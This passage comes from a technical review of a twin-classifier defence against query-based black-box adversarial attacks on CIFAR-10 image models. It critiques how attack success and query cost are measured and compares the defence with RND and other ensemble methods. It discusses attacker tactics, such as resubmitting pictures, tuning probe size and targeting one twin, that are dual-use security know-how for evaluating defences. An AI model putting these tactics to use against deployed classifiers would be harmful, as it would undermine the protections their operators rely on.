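Consider an idealised case in which the gap between the models is much larger than any change a single step can make. In a mixed comparison, the sign then depends only on which model answered which query. It carries no information about the step and is wrong half of the time. Mixed comparisons happen with probability 2p(1 − p), so the total chance of a wrong decision is

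p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² × θ/180°.

For p = 1/2 this gives:

| Angle between the gradients | Wrong decisions from mixed pairs | Wrong decisions when h answers both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (they agree) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 90° | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 180° (opposite) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An attacker who guessed would be wrong half the time. If the two models have identical gradients but their scores differ by enough, the attacker is wrong a quarter of the time. Putting the gradients at right angles raises this only to three eighths, and is hard to achieve with two accurate models.

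Even a small gap can decide the sign of a mixed comparison. In the earlier example, the probe changed each margin by 0.005, so any larger gap would be enough. Two ordinarily trained networks will often differ by more than that on images where they are not almost certain. Most of the confusion should therefore come from having a second model, even one trained without a special loss. This fits the large drop in attack success that Farshadfar and colleagues found with a twin trained on cross-entropy alone.

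### Why a quarter of decisions can be wrong without stopping the attack

Jamieson and colleagues also studied searchers who see only which of two points is better, and sometimes get the wrong answer. How fast the error shrinks depends on whether the answers become less reliable as the two points get closer in value. With Gaussian noise, they become less reliable because a tiny difference is easily lost, and the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. If each comparison is right with some fixed probability above 1/2, however small the difference, the error can shrink exponentially in √(T/d).

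Twins whose gradients agree belong to the second group. Half of the comparisons come from a single model and are correct for any small step, so the attacker is right three times in four even when the difference is tiny. A majority vote over nine independent comparisons would be right about 95% of the time. Averaging the measured slopes in the earlier example would take nearly 200 pairs to be as accurate, because a few huge errors dominate the average, whereas each counts as only one vote in a majority vote.

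The exponential rate again assumes a bowl-shaped function. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes later work on both kinds of unreliable comparison, whose guarantees are also for convex problems. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of noise is a reason to doubt that alternation is as disruptive as its standard deviation suggests.

Alternating may do even less damage to Square Attack because the attack reuses the lowest margin so far, whereas the idealised calculation assumes a new answer for the current picture at every decision. Suppose h's margin is always 0.06 below f's, and their gradients agree. Once the attacker has stored a margin from h, they reject nearly every answer from f because it looks worse, but they still judge answers from h correctly because they are comparing h with h.

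The attacker still makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time, but only by rejecting changes to the image that would have helped. It ends up attacking h alone and wasting the queries that f answers, which roughly doubles the number of queries it needs. The gap between real twins varies from input to input, so an unusually low stored value could delay the attack further.

### The twin is also a target

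Javeri and colleagues' defence always returns the label that f would give. Their second function changes only the scores, so an attacker who follows its gradient is misled. They can therefore let p approach 0 and use the altered scores for every query.

Setting p to 0 in DTF would remove the defence. The twin h would answer every query, so the gap noise would vanish and the attacker would be estimating the gradient of one ordinary model. At any value of p, the attacker succeeds on a query if h answers it with the wrong label, whatever label f would have given.

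Some of the "wrong" decisions in the table are therefore correct for fooling h, although they mislead an attacker who wants to fool f. They come from comparisons in which h answered both queries, and they make up a third of the "wrong" decisions when the gradients are at right angles.

For the same reason, the bias in the mean estimate slows the attacker's progress on each model but lets it make progress on both at once. If the two gradients are equally long and p is 1/2, a small step against their average lowers both margins unless the gradients are exactly opposite. If the gradients are at right angles, the step lowers each margin 71% as much as a step of the same length against that model's own gradient would.

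That slower progress can matter when the attacker is close to the limit on how much they may change the image. Suppose both models have a margin of 0.80, their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, and the margins fall linearly. With an ℓ2 bound of 1, an attacker who targets only f lowers its margin to −0.20 and fools it. An attacker who uses the average gradient lowers both margins to about 0.09 and fools neither model.

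In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove that answering each query with a randomly chosen classifier can mislead even attackers who know all the weights. For linear classifiers with two classes, following the gradient of the expected loss is equivalent to attacking an averaged "auxiliary" classifier that may not be one of the models in use. The attack can therefore fail even when a change within the allowed size would fool one of the real models. An evaluator who tests only this attack will overrate the defence, and Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that training models to have dissimilar gradients can inflate the measured robustness.

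Different slopes thus offer some protection against an attacker who averages over both twins, but much less against one who concentrates on either. Dbouk and Shanbhag count a change as adversarial if it lowers the system's expected accuracy on the picture, so fooling one of two equally likely models is enough. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) likewise has the attacker maximise the expected error. When p is 1/2, a picture that fools only h is mislabelled on half of its submissions, so an attacker who needs just one wrong label can keep submitting it and will need two tries on average.

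## Measuring attack success and query cost

Tests of defences against query attacks usually report how often each attack succeeds and how many queries it takes, but definitions of success vary. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, sorts papers by which of three conditions they require: the label is wrong, the attacker stays within a query budget, and the altered picture stays within a distance bound.

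Farshadfar and colleagues use the common definition of attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified pictures for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within the budget. Pictures that the classifier already gets wrong don't count, since nobody needs to attack them. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, prefer success rate to robust accuracy, the share of all pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack, because robust accuracy also depends on how good the model was to begin with. It is easy to convert one to the other:

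robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

NES succeeds on 86% of the pictures that the undefended base model f labels correctly, so f's robust accuracy against that attack is about 13%.

The usual measure of query cost is the average number of queries per successful attack, which excludes queries made in failed attacks.

### Why the average can fall when a defence works

Suppose an attacker tries to alter 100 pictures so that a network misclassifies them, with a budget of 1,000 queries for each. Without a defence, the attacker succeeds after 50 queries on each of 50 easy pictures and after 300 on each of 50 harder ones, so the average is 175 queries per successful attack. With a defence, the easy pictures take 70 queries each and the attacker fails on all the harder ones. Every picture has become harder to attack, but the average has fallen by 60%, to 70, because it no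 longer includes the harder pictures.

The average number of queries can be misleading without the success rate. When Javeri and colleagues tested Square Attack with an ℓ2 bound on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 87.76% of images against an undefended ResNet-18, using an average of 466 queries. Against their own defence, it succeeded on 4.15%, using an average of 21. Judged by the average alone, the attack would seem to be 22 times more efficient against the defended model.

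The remedy is to count all queries, including those spent on failures, and divide by the number of successes. If S is the success rate and every failed attack uses up its whole budget B, then

queries spent per success = average per successful attack + B × (1 − S)/S.

This rises from 175 to 70 + 1,000 = 1,070 in the example, and from about 600 to about 23,100 in the Square Attack test.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), which starts query attacks from examples made on substitute models, reports the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of successes. In one test, plain NES succeeded on 38.1% of pictures against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 4,000 queries per picture. It used 7,371 queries per success, whereas the usual average, over successes only, would have been about 870.

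Queries spent per success is also a flawed measure, because it depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of 10,000, the defended figure in the example would be 10,070, though the defence is the same. A sensible attacker who doesn't mind which pictures they break would also give up early. If they stopped at 70 queries per picture, they would break the 50 easy ones with 7,000 queries, or 140 per success. Without the defence, they would do best to stop at 50 queries per picture, which works out at 100 per success. The defence therefore adds only 40% to the queries this attacker needs, while an attacker who needs one particular hard picture may be unable to break it at all.

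### Success at every budget

The most complete report is a curve of success rate against query budget. In the example, the undefended curve reaches 50% at 50 queries and 100% at 300, while the defended curve reaches 50% at 70 and stays there. Readers can see that the defence lowers the success rate or leaves it unchanged at every budget, and can look up the budget they care about.

*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) plots this curve and reports the area under it. It gives both the average over successes and the average over all pictures, and describes the first as more useful. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also reports an average over all pictures, counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries. The area up to the budget equals the budget minus this kind of average, so the two measures give the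 same information. In the example, the average over all pictures rises from 175 to 535, and the area falls from 825 to 465.

Dashtbani and colleagues give attack success rates at four budgets for several defences on CIFAR-10. These include RND with noise of size 0.01 and their own Random Logit Scaling, which multiplies the logits by a random factor (between 0.5 and 1,000 in this test). They don't name the attack, but the figures resemble their results for Square Attack.

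| Query budget | Success against RND | Success against Random Logit Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.1% | 44.5% |
| 2,000 | 79.1% | 44.5% |
| 5,000 | 81.8% | 44.5% |
| 10,000 | 86.4% | 46.2% |

The team argues that the nearly flat column shows its defence stops attacks instead of postponing them. That is a fair use of such a table, but the last row is suspect. If all four RND figures came from the same runs, the successes added between 5,000 and 10,000 queries would have averaged about 2,600 queries each, which is impossible because each must have taken more than 5,000. The team probably ran each budget separately.

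The last row may also use a different denominator. With RND, the network labels about 94.75% of pictures correctly, so 81.8% of all pictures equals 86.3% of the correctly labelled ones. Nearly all of the final rise could therefore come from leaving out pictures the network already got wrong.

### One defence, two very different results

Three teams at Sharif University of Technology tested RND with noise of size 0.01 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each result below gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

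| | Farshadfar and colleagues | Dashtbani and colleagues | Javeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query budget | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Perturbation bound | Not stated | ℓ∞, 0.05 | ℓ∞, 0.05 |
| NES, no defence | 86%, 342 | 99.48%, 347 | – |
| NES, RND | 18.23%, 407 | 96.31%, 528 | – |
| Bandits, no defence | 84%, 158 | 100%, 213 | 98.03%, 186 |
| Bandits, RND | 39.29%, 76 | 46.64%, 358 | 41.47%, 186 |

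According to the first column, RND stops most NES attacks. According to the second, it stops almost none.

The tenfold difference in budgets cannot explain the gap. If the successful attacks in the second column averaged 528 queries, at most 52.8% of them could have taken 1,000 queries or more, because a larger share would push the average above 528 even if all the others took none. At least 47.2% of the successes therefore took fewer than 1,000 queries. That is about 45% of all the pictures attacked, two and a half times the 18% in the first column, and the true share is probably well above this minimum.

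Even without a defence, Dashtbani and colleagues' version of NES was faster than the other. The other version broke only 86% of pictures within 1,000 queries, at an average of 342. If Dashtbani and colleagues' attack had done the same, its remaining successes, each taking more than 1,000 queries, would have raised its overall average to at least 431, but the team reports 347.

The perturbation bound could account for some of this. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the ℓ∞ bound to 0.1, Bandits' success against RND rose from 46.64% to 90.54%. The choice of norm also matters. Javeri and colleagues found that Bandits succeeded on 41.47% of images with the ℓ∞ bound but only 11.63% with an ℓ2 bound of 1. However, a much tighter bound in the first column should have lowered Bandits' success as well as NES's, and the three Bandits results against RND are fairly close. The cause is more likely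 to be how the teams set up NES.

Step size is one possible explanation. Both teams used 30 samples for each gradient estimate. If each sample takes one query, 1,000 queries allow 33 steps. Dashtbani and colleagues changed each pixel value by 0.01 per step, so their attacker could reach the bound in five steps. With steps of 0.001, the attacker could change a pixel value by no more than 0.033 in 1,000 queries, even if every step went in the same direction. Farshadfar and colleagues don't give their step size.

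Probe size is a more likely explanation, though neither team lists it for NES. RND works best when the probe is much smaller than the noise. When Qin and colleagues used noise of 0.02 and a probe of 0.001, NES failed on 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images, even with 10,000 queries. A small probe and a limit of 1,000 queries could plausibly reduce the attack's success rate to 18%.

Even tests that look identical can give different success rates. In one table, Dashtbani and colleagues report a success rate of 56.76% for Square Attack against RND on ResNet-18. Javeri and colleagues report 80.52% with the same noise, bound and budget of 1,000 queries.

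Attackers can choose their own settings, so the best guide to how much a defence protects is the highest success rate anyone has achieved against it within a given budget and bound. By that standard, the 18% reflects one configuration of NES more than it reflects the strength of RND. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, recommends running transfer attacks until their success rates level off. The same reasoning applies equally to query-based attacks, because a fixed, arbitrary query limit can make a slow attack look weak.

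### When is a random classifier fooled?

A picture that fools only one twin gets the wrong label only some of the times it is submitted, so the evaluator has to decide which pictures count as successes.

Most query attacks stop at the first wrong answer. Qin and colleagues, for example, treat an attack as successful once the margin falls below zero. Suppose that an attack on a pair of twins stops this way for 60 of 100 pictures. When the evaluator checks the altered pictures against each model separately, 20 fool both, 30 fool only f and 10 fool only h. If each model answers half of the queries, the same run supports three different success rates:

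| Criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong answer during the attack | 60% |
| A wrong answer when someone submits the final picture once more | 40% |
| Both models fooled | 20% |

The right measure of attack success depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs only one wrong answer, but one who wants a picture to fool the system whenever anybody submits it has to fool both models.

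*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises attackers to look for examples that stay adversarial over many random draws, and to check that the attack works with the randomness switched off. For twins, the second check means attacking f alone and h alone. If an attack cannot break either model by itself, its failure against the pair is not evidence that alternation helps.

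*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) takes the strictest view, counting an attack as successful if any of N submissions of the same picture gets a wrong answer. If each submission independently gets the right label with probability q, all N do so with probability q^N. A picture that gets the right label 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting it in all of ten submissions. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting a picture doesn't help the attacker. Among the 100 pictures above, the expected success rate rises from 40% with one submission to 50% with two and 59% with five, and approaches 60% as N grows. Reporting success for several values of N would cover most attackers' needs.

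### Errors that need no attack

Another drawback of stopping at the first wrong answer is that even an accurate model's ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks. On the CIFAR-10 test set, f mislabels 564 pictures and its preferred twin, h, mislabels 613. Of the 9,436 pictures that f gets right, h therefore gets between 49 and 613 wrong, or 0.5% to 6.5%. If an evaluator selects the pictures using f alone and then attacks the pair, these errors can count as successes as soon as h answers, even if the attacker has changed nothing.

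Random noise can make the problem worse, because every query is another chance for an error. If noise makes a network mislabel an unaltered picture 1% of the time, submitting that picture 100 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong label.

The RND results may show this effect. Doubling the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 should mislead an attacker more, but Bandits' success rose from 39% to 50% in tests by Farshadfar and colleagues and from 47% to 55% in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues. The first team says the larger noise lowered the network's accuracy. Counting the extra mistakes as successful attacks would produce this pattern, though neither team measured how many there were.

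Evaluators can largely avoid the problem by attacking only pictures that both twins label correctly. They can also run a control by submitting each unaltered picture as many times as the attack would query the defence. Any wrong labels in the control are the defence's own errors.

### Accuracy, scores and repeated runs

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the classifier worse for everyone, so a report also needs to include accuracy on clean inputs. For twin models, this means the accuracy of each model and of the mixture that customers get.

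Customers who use the scores also need to know how far the defence distorts them. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance between the class probabilities with and without RND on CIFAR-10. With noise of 0.01, the average was 0.033, but the maximum was 1.354. The largest possible distance is 1.414, which occurs when the network switches from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another, so the average can be small even if a few changes are drastic. Javeri and colleagues report an average of 0.11 for RND, but the two averages are not comparable because theirs sums the absolute changes and was measured on ImageNet. For twins, the natural measure is the distance between f's and h's probabilities for the same unaltered picture.

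Dashtbani and colleagues also measured calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The error rose from 0.027 without a defence to 0.045 with RND noise of 0.02. Customers who rely on confidence scores would notice this more than a small loss of accuracy.

Random defences also give slightly different results each time. Byun and colleagues ran their noise defence five times, and with noise of 0.01, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.57%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a large comparison of attacks, repeated its ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 pictures, one from each class, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Smaller differences need more care, because at a success rate of 40%, sampling 1,000 pictures gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Training twins is random too, so an evaluator should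 train several twins with the same settings to find out whether one good result was luck.

A report on twin models has to give the selection probability p, because the success rate depends on it. Farshadfar and colleagues do not give it. In the example of 100 pictures, 30 fooled only f and 10 fooled only h. If f answered 90% of queries instead of half, the success rate for a single new submission would rise from 40% to 48%, with the same models and altered pictures.

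## What the experiments on Divergent Twins Fencing found

Farshadfar and colleagues tested DTF by running the NES and Bandits attacks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. NES averaged 30 measurements for each gradient estimate. All the models were ResNet-18s, and the base model f stayed the same throughout. The team attacked f alone, f alternating with each of 15 versions of the twin h, and f protected by RND, a defence that adds noise to every input.

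These are the main results. The query averages cover successful attacks only.

| Defence | NES success | NES average queries | Bandits success | Bandits average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 342 | 84% | 158 |
| Alternation with an ordinarily trained twin | 35.5% | 403 | 39.4% | 57 |
| DTF (β = 0.1, δ = 0.0001) | 19.9% | 410 | 35.0% | 69 |
| DTF, multi-step training | 20.0% | 402 | 33.6% | 53 |
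| RND, noise 0.01 | 18.2% | 407 | 39.3% | 76 |
| RND, noise 0.02 | 22.3% | 378 | 49.5% | 84 |

DTF cut successful NES attacks by more than three quarters and successful Bandits attacks by more than half. The article's closing claim that attack success falls to about half its undefended level understates this reduction.

### Alternation does most of the work

The second row of the table pairs f with a twin trained only on cross-entropy. That twin is just another accurate classifier, so its protection comes entirely from alternation. It cut the attack success rate by 50 percentage points for NES and 45 for Bandits. Adding the similarity term to the loss cut it by a further 16 points for NES and 4 for Bandits. Alternation therefore accounts for about 76% of the total drop for NES and 91% for Bandits.

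The special loss looks slightly less effective in percentage points than it was, because the ordinary twin left fewer successful attacks to prevent. It stopped 44% of the NES attacks that still worked against the ordinary twin, which is a useful gain, but only 11% of such Bandits attacks.

The ordinary twin was apparently a copy of f with some extra normal training, so it was probably very similar to f. Even so, alternating between the two stopped most of the attacks, as the earlier analysis of small gaps between scores would suggest.

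However, the team doesn't report the most informative comparison, an attack on a system that alternates between f and the independently trained network f′. f′ probably differs from f more than a retrained copy does, and might protect better. If that pair had limited NES to 25%, for example, the special loss would improve protection by 5 points instead of 16.

### Pushing the twins further apart did not help

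Thirteen of the twins used the single-step DTF loss with different settings. Six had β = 0.1 and six had β = 0.2, with δ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.2 in each group. The table below gives averages for each group, with the range in brackets.

| β | Number of twins | Accuracy of h | NES success | Bandits success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94.3% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 93.9% | 20.4% (19.9–21.2%) | 36.1% (35.0–36.7%) |
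| 0.2 | 6 | 93.5% | 20.0% (19.6–20.3%) | 38.7% (37.6–39.6%) |
| 1 | 1 | 93.9% | 19.8% | 35.4% |

Doubling β, which pushes the twins harder towards different answers, made almost no difference to the NES attack and made the Bandits attack more successful. Two of the six twins with β = 0.2 did slightly worse against Bandits than the ordinary twin. The team had expected a stronger push to make more attacks fail, as it should if attacks fail because the twins give different answers.

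Bandits' success rate is 2.6 points higher against the twins with β = 0.2. This may be partly because these twins make more ordinary mistakes, which can count as successful attacks. But their accuracy is only about half a point lower on average, so the extra mistakes probably explain only some of the difference.

The twin with β = 1 doesn't fit the pattern. Its accuracy and its success rate against Bandits are both typical of a twin with β = 0.1. The attack results strengthen the suspicion, already raised by the high accuracy, that the article lists the wrong β.

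The size of the training noise, δ, mattered even less. Farshadfar and colleagues say that a larger δ weakens the defence, but with β = 0.1, raising δ from 0.0001 to 0.2 increased attack success by only 0.6 points for NES and 1.7 for Bandits, with no steady trend in between. They also raise the objection that DTF might owe its effect to the same kind of noise as RND, and reply that DTF adds noise only during training. The results help to answer the objection more convincingly, since a 2,000-fold change in the noise hardly affected the defence.

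NES's success rate stayed close to 20% for every twin trained with the similarity term, and RND brought it down to about the same level. This may be because 20% is a floor for this version of NES. Once an attacker's gradient estimates are mostly noise, adding more noise cannot weaken the attack much further, because the attacker is in effect making random changes to the picture. Random changes fool this network fairly often. Adding RND noise of size 0.02 to unaltered pictures lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 90.6%, and an attacker can make larger changes and try many of them. Running NES with meaningless scores in place of the real ones would show where the floor is. If it is near 20%, the NES test cannot show whether DTF or RND is the better defence.

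The team's preferred setting, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, had the lowest Bandits success rate of the 13. Some of its lead is probably luck, because the team chose it using the same pictures and attacks it reported. The average for β = 0.1 is a safer guide, and by that measure the benefit of the special loss is about 15 points for NES and 3 for Bandits. With about 9,400 pictures attacked, the standard error of each success rate is only about half a point, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. But all of these comparisons use the same ordinary twin, and another might have done better or worse.

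The multi-step variant had the lowest Bandits success rate of all. Compared with the single-step twin with the same β and δ, it reduced success from 35.9% to 33.6% for Bandits and from 20.4% to 20.0% for NES. The team trained the multi-step twin for only half as many epochs, each of which took longer, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

### Does an attack cost more?

Farshadfar's 2023 thesis introduced DTF to make attacks succeed less often and require more effort. The team measured effort by the average number of queries per successful attack, which rose by 20% for NES but fell by 56% for Bandits. The team calls this fall undesirable but negligible compared with the drop in success rate, and notes that the average covers only the images on which the attack still succeeded.

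Counting the queries spent on failed attacks changes the results. The figures below are total queries per successful attack, assuming that every failed attack used its full budget of 1,000.

| Defence | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 505 | 348 |
| Alternation with an ordinarily trained twin | 2,219 | 1,598 |
| DTF (β = 0.1, δ = 0.0001) | 4,445 | 1,929 |
| DTF, multi-step training | 4,400 | 2,032 |
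| RND, noise 0.01 | 4,892 | 1,621 |
| RND, noise 0.02 | 3,860 | 1,103 |

By this measure, NES needs 8.8 times as many queries against DTF, and Bandits needs 5.5 times as many. Alternating with the ordinary twin already multiplies the queries by 4.4 for NES and 4.6 for Bandits. Adding the special loss doubles the queries for NES but increases them by only 21% for Bandits.

DTF increases the number of queries for an attacker who uses the full query budget on every picture. The increase comes almost entirely from failed attacks, which account for 91% of the queries made against DTF with NES and 96% with Bandits. Successful attacks needed only slightly more queries with NES, and far fewer with Bandits.

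An attacker who doesn't mind which pictures they break can save many of these queries by giving up early on each picture. Bandits' successes against DTF took 69 queries on average, so at least half of them must have taken fewer than 138. An attacker who stopped at 138 queries per picture would therefore break at least 17.5% of the pictures, using no more than about 790 queries per success. That is less than half the 1,929 in the table, but still more than double the undefended figure.

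The average query counts also suggest what a larger budget would do. At most 14% of Bandits' successful attacks on DTF can have taken 500 queries or more, so few succeeded in the second half of the budget, and extra queries would probably have added little. NES's successful attacks averaged 410 queries, not far below the 500 expected if successes were spread evenly across the budget. Many attacks were probably still succeeding near the end, so DTF may only have delayed some of the NES attacks that the team counted as failures.

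### Is DTF better than RND?

Farshadfar and colleagues conclude that DTF performs slightly better than RND overall. They compare their preferred twin with RND at its better noise level, 0.01. NES succeeded 1.6 points less often against RND, and Bandits succeeded 4.3 points less often against DTF. (The article's text credits DTF with a "higher success rate" against Bandits, which must refer to the success of the defence.)

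The team gives more weight to Bandits because it is the stronger attack on an undefended model. It also succeeded more often against both defences, so an attacker limited to these two methods would choose it, and DTF would then do better than RND. That advantage depends on the special loss, because Bandits' success rates against the ordinary twin and RND were almost identical, at 39.4% and 39.3%. With β = 0.2, DTF's average lead over RND was only about half a point.

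DTF is also slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures. An even mixture of f and h labelled 94.1% of them correctly, compared with 93.77% for RND with noise of 0.01. Against Bandits, DTF has a robust accuracy of 61% and RND 57%, but against NES, RND is slightly ahead, at 77% to 75%.

The team did not treat the two defences equally, however. It chose the best of 13 settings for DTF but tried only the two noise levels that RND's inventors, Qin and colleagues, had recommended. It also left out their stronger version of RND, in which the operator first fine-tunes the model on noisy pictures so that it can tolerate more noise. That version would have been a fairer match for DTF, which also needs extra training, whereas basic RND needs no training and no second model.

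DTF can compete with RND under these conditions, with slightly better accuracy but twice the memory for weights. A four-point lead on one attack, from one twin, is not enough to show that DTF is the better defence.

### What the tests leave out

The largest gap is the choice of attacks. Bandits is strong against an undefended model but seems unusually easy to disrupt. Dashtbani and colleagues ran five attacks on a ResNet-18 protected by RND with noise of 0.01, and Bandits did worst by a wide margin:

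| Attack | Success against RND |
|---|---|
| NES | 96.3% |
| Square Attack | 89.8% |
| ZO-signSGD | 88.1% |
| SignHunter | 73.7% |
| Bandits | 46.6% |

ZO-signSGD is a gradient-estimating attack similar to NES, while SignHunter searches directly for the sign of each gradient entry. These tests allowed 10,000 queries per picture, but the pattern was similar when Javeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000. Bandits succeeded on 41% of pictures, SignHunter on 66% and Square Attack on 81%. Javeri and colleagues also tried BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels but can change them completely. It succeeded on 83% of pictures with RND and 80% without it, so RND gave no protection against this attack.

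Twins may respond differently to these attacks, since a gap between two models is a different kind of disturbance from input noise. But the 35% for Bandits does not indicate how DTF would do against Square Attack, and there is reason to expect DTF to do worse, because Square Attack can end up attacking only one twin.

The team did not try decision-based attacks either, so how much alternation would affect them is unknown. It affects these attacks only where the twins give different labels. Such disagreements are rare on ordinary pictures but probably common near the boundary between two classes, where these attacks do most of their searching.

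Farshadfar and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. They considered users who submit the same picture repeatedly, and suggested adding a tiny amount of noise to the scores so that the answers would always vary, but did not test this. Even basic tuning by an attacker can matter a great deal. Qin and colleagues let their attackers choose the best probe size and number of repeated queries against RND with noise of 0.02, on a larger CIFAR-10 network and with 10,000 queries per picture. NES then failed on only 5% of pictures and Square Attack on 12%.

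All the DTF results come from one small network design and one dataset of small images. Other defences have given very different results on larger images. For example, a defence tested by Dashtbani and colleagues that adds random noise to the logits held Bandits to 51% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but to 82% on ImageNet with the larger ResNet-50.

Farshadfar and colleagues justify their strict limit on accuracy loss by arguing that f's accuracy is already close to the best a ResNet-18 can reach on CIFAR-10. But Dashtbani and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95.53% accuracy on the same data, so a better base model was possible, and it might have given the twin more room to differ.

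Repeated runs would have taken little time. NES took about an hour to attack the whole test set, and Bandits took about 40 minutes, so the team could have trained and attacked five more ordinary twins in about half a day. That would have shown how much the results vary between twins. It would also have shown whether chance explains an unexplained result in the ablation, where NES's successful attacks averaged 358 queries on the twin with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 but between 402 and 415 on every other twin.

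Repeating an attack on the same twins would also show whether it fails on the same pictures each time. If each Bandits attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed on a given picture 82% of the time. Failures probably cluster on the harder pictures, so the true figure would be lower, but an attacker with a larger query budget could still benefit from repeating the attack.

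The paper also omits some basic details, including the norm and size of the perturbation bound. The team probably used an ℓ∞ bound of about 0.05, because Bandits' success rate against RND is close to what Javeri and colleagues found with that bound and far above their result with an ℓ2 bound. But without a defence, Bandits succeeded on 98% of pictures in their tests and only 84% here, so the bound or the attack settings must have differed.

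The article also omits the probability that f answers a query and doesn't make clear whether a successful picture has to fool f, h or whichever model answers. If the team counted a wrong answer from either twin as a success, the results may understate DTF's protection, because requiring a picture to fool both would lower the attack success rates against DTF and leave the undefended rates unchanged.

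No independent team appears to have tested DTF. The two later studies from Sharif University of Technology were natural places to do so, since both attack a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Sadeghzadeh Mesgar co-authored both. Dashtbani and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues each compare their own defence with at least four others, but neither study includes or cites DTF. Both teams released their code, but the DTF article links to none, so anyone trying to reproduce its results would have to guess the perturbation bound, the attackers' probe sizes and how often each twin answers.

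## Other ways to train and serve several models

The designer of a twin defence has to decide how to make the second model differ from the first and, separately, which model answers each query. DTF pushes the twins' outputs apart and picks one at random. Between 2017 and 2022, other teams made different choices on both points. Their results show which kinds of training give models different weaknesses, and which ways of serving the models give a query attacker inconsistent answers. Most of these teams wanted to stop attacks from transferring between models, so their results don't show how DTF would do against NES or Square Attack.

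### Pushing the gradients apart

*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, which penalises similar gradients instead of similar outputs, trains a new network against a frozen reference network of the same design, using the loss

CrossEntropy(new network) + λ × CosineSimilarity(input gradient of the reference, input gradient of the new network).

With λ at 30, the two gradients end up almost exactly at right angles. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where "ordinary" means two networks that differ only in their random starting weights:

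| Design | Gradient cosine, ordinary | Gradient cosine, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.383 | 0.007 | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.134 | 0.002 | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 92.5% | 87.0% |

The penalty lowers accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, well over the one-point limit that Farshadfar and colleagues set for DTF. It also can't help much on the ResNets, because the gradients of two ordinary ResNet-20s are already about 82° apart (a cosine of 0.134). In the idealised case of twins with a large gap between their scores, an attacker who compares answers makes the wrong decision 36.4% of the time at 82° and 37.5% at 90°. DTF's twin starts as a copy of f, so the angle between their gradients is probably much smaller. Training h from new random weights might widen the angle without lowering accuracy.

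The penalty's effect on transfer depended heavily on the network's architecture. Against a momentum-based attack that changes inputs by up to 0.05 and produces examples that transfer well, the penalty improved robustness by 55.8% for VGG-11 but only 22.4% for ResNet-20 and 17.4% for ResNet-32. The paper suggests that skip connections, which carry a signal past some of a ResNet's layers, help adversarial examples transfer. DTF uses a ResNet, so the ResNet figures are more relevant to it.

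This method protects a single deployed network, and the reference network never answers queries. Someone who queries the deployed network sees one fixed function and can attack it in the usual way. Kariyappa and colleagues earlier used differing gradients to protect an ensemble, but their method required changing the nonlinear functions inside every network.

### Penalising transfer itself

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, trained sets of three to eight networks together on CIFAR-10, aiming to stop adversarial examples for one network from fooling the others. They began with a penalty on the angle between gradients. This helped a little early in training, when the networks correctly labelled 30% to 40% of the adversarial examples made for other members of the set. As training went on, the gradients kept moving apart, but the examples transferred better again, and accuracy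 on them fell to 21% by the end.

Their explanation is that the angle between gradients predicts transfer only if the loss changes linearly, which it doesn't. Suppose a step of length 1, chosen to attack one network, is at right angles to another network's gradient. To a first approximation, the second network's loss stays the same. But if that loss has a second derivative of 4 along the step, it rises by ½ × 4 × 1² = 2. A rise from 0.05 to 2.05 cuts the probability of the correct class from 95% to 13%. Low transfer therefore requires fairly smooth losses as well as different gradients.

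The 21% seems to conflict with the better results for orthogonal networks, but the set-ups were quite different. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained three networks at once and gave the angle penalty a weight of 0.5, while the orthogonal networks were trained against one frozen reference with a weight of 30. Abdelnabi and Fritz say the penalty was less helpful with more than two networks, so it might work better for a pair of twins.

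Penalising transfer directly gave much better results. For each pair of networks, one term adds a multiple of the gradient of one network's loss to the picture and penalises any rise in the other network's loss. A similar term changes every pixel value by up to about 0.031, to imitate an attack with an ℓ∞ bound. With these terms alone, accuracy on other members' adversarial examples was 85.9%. Adding the angle penalty for only about the first eight epochs raised it to 96.2%.

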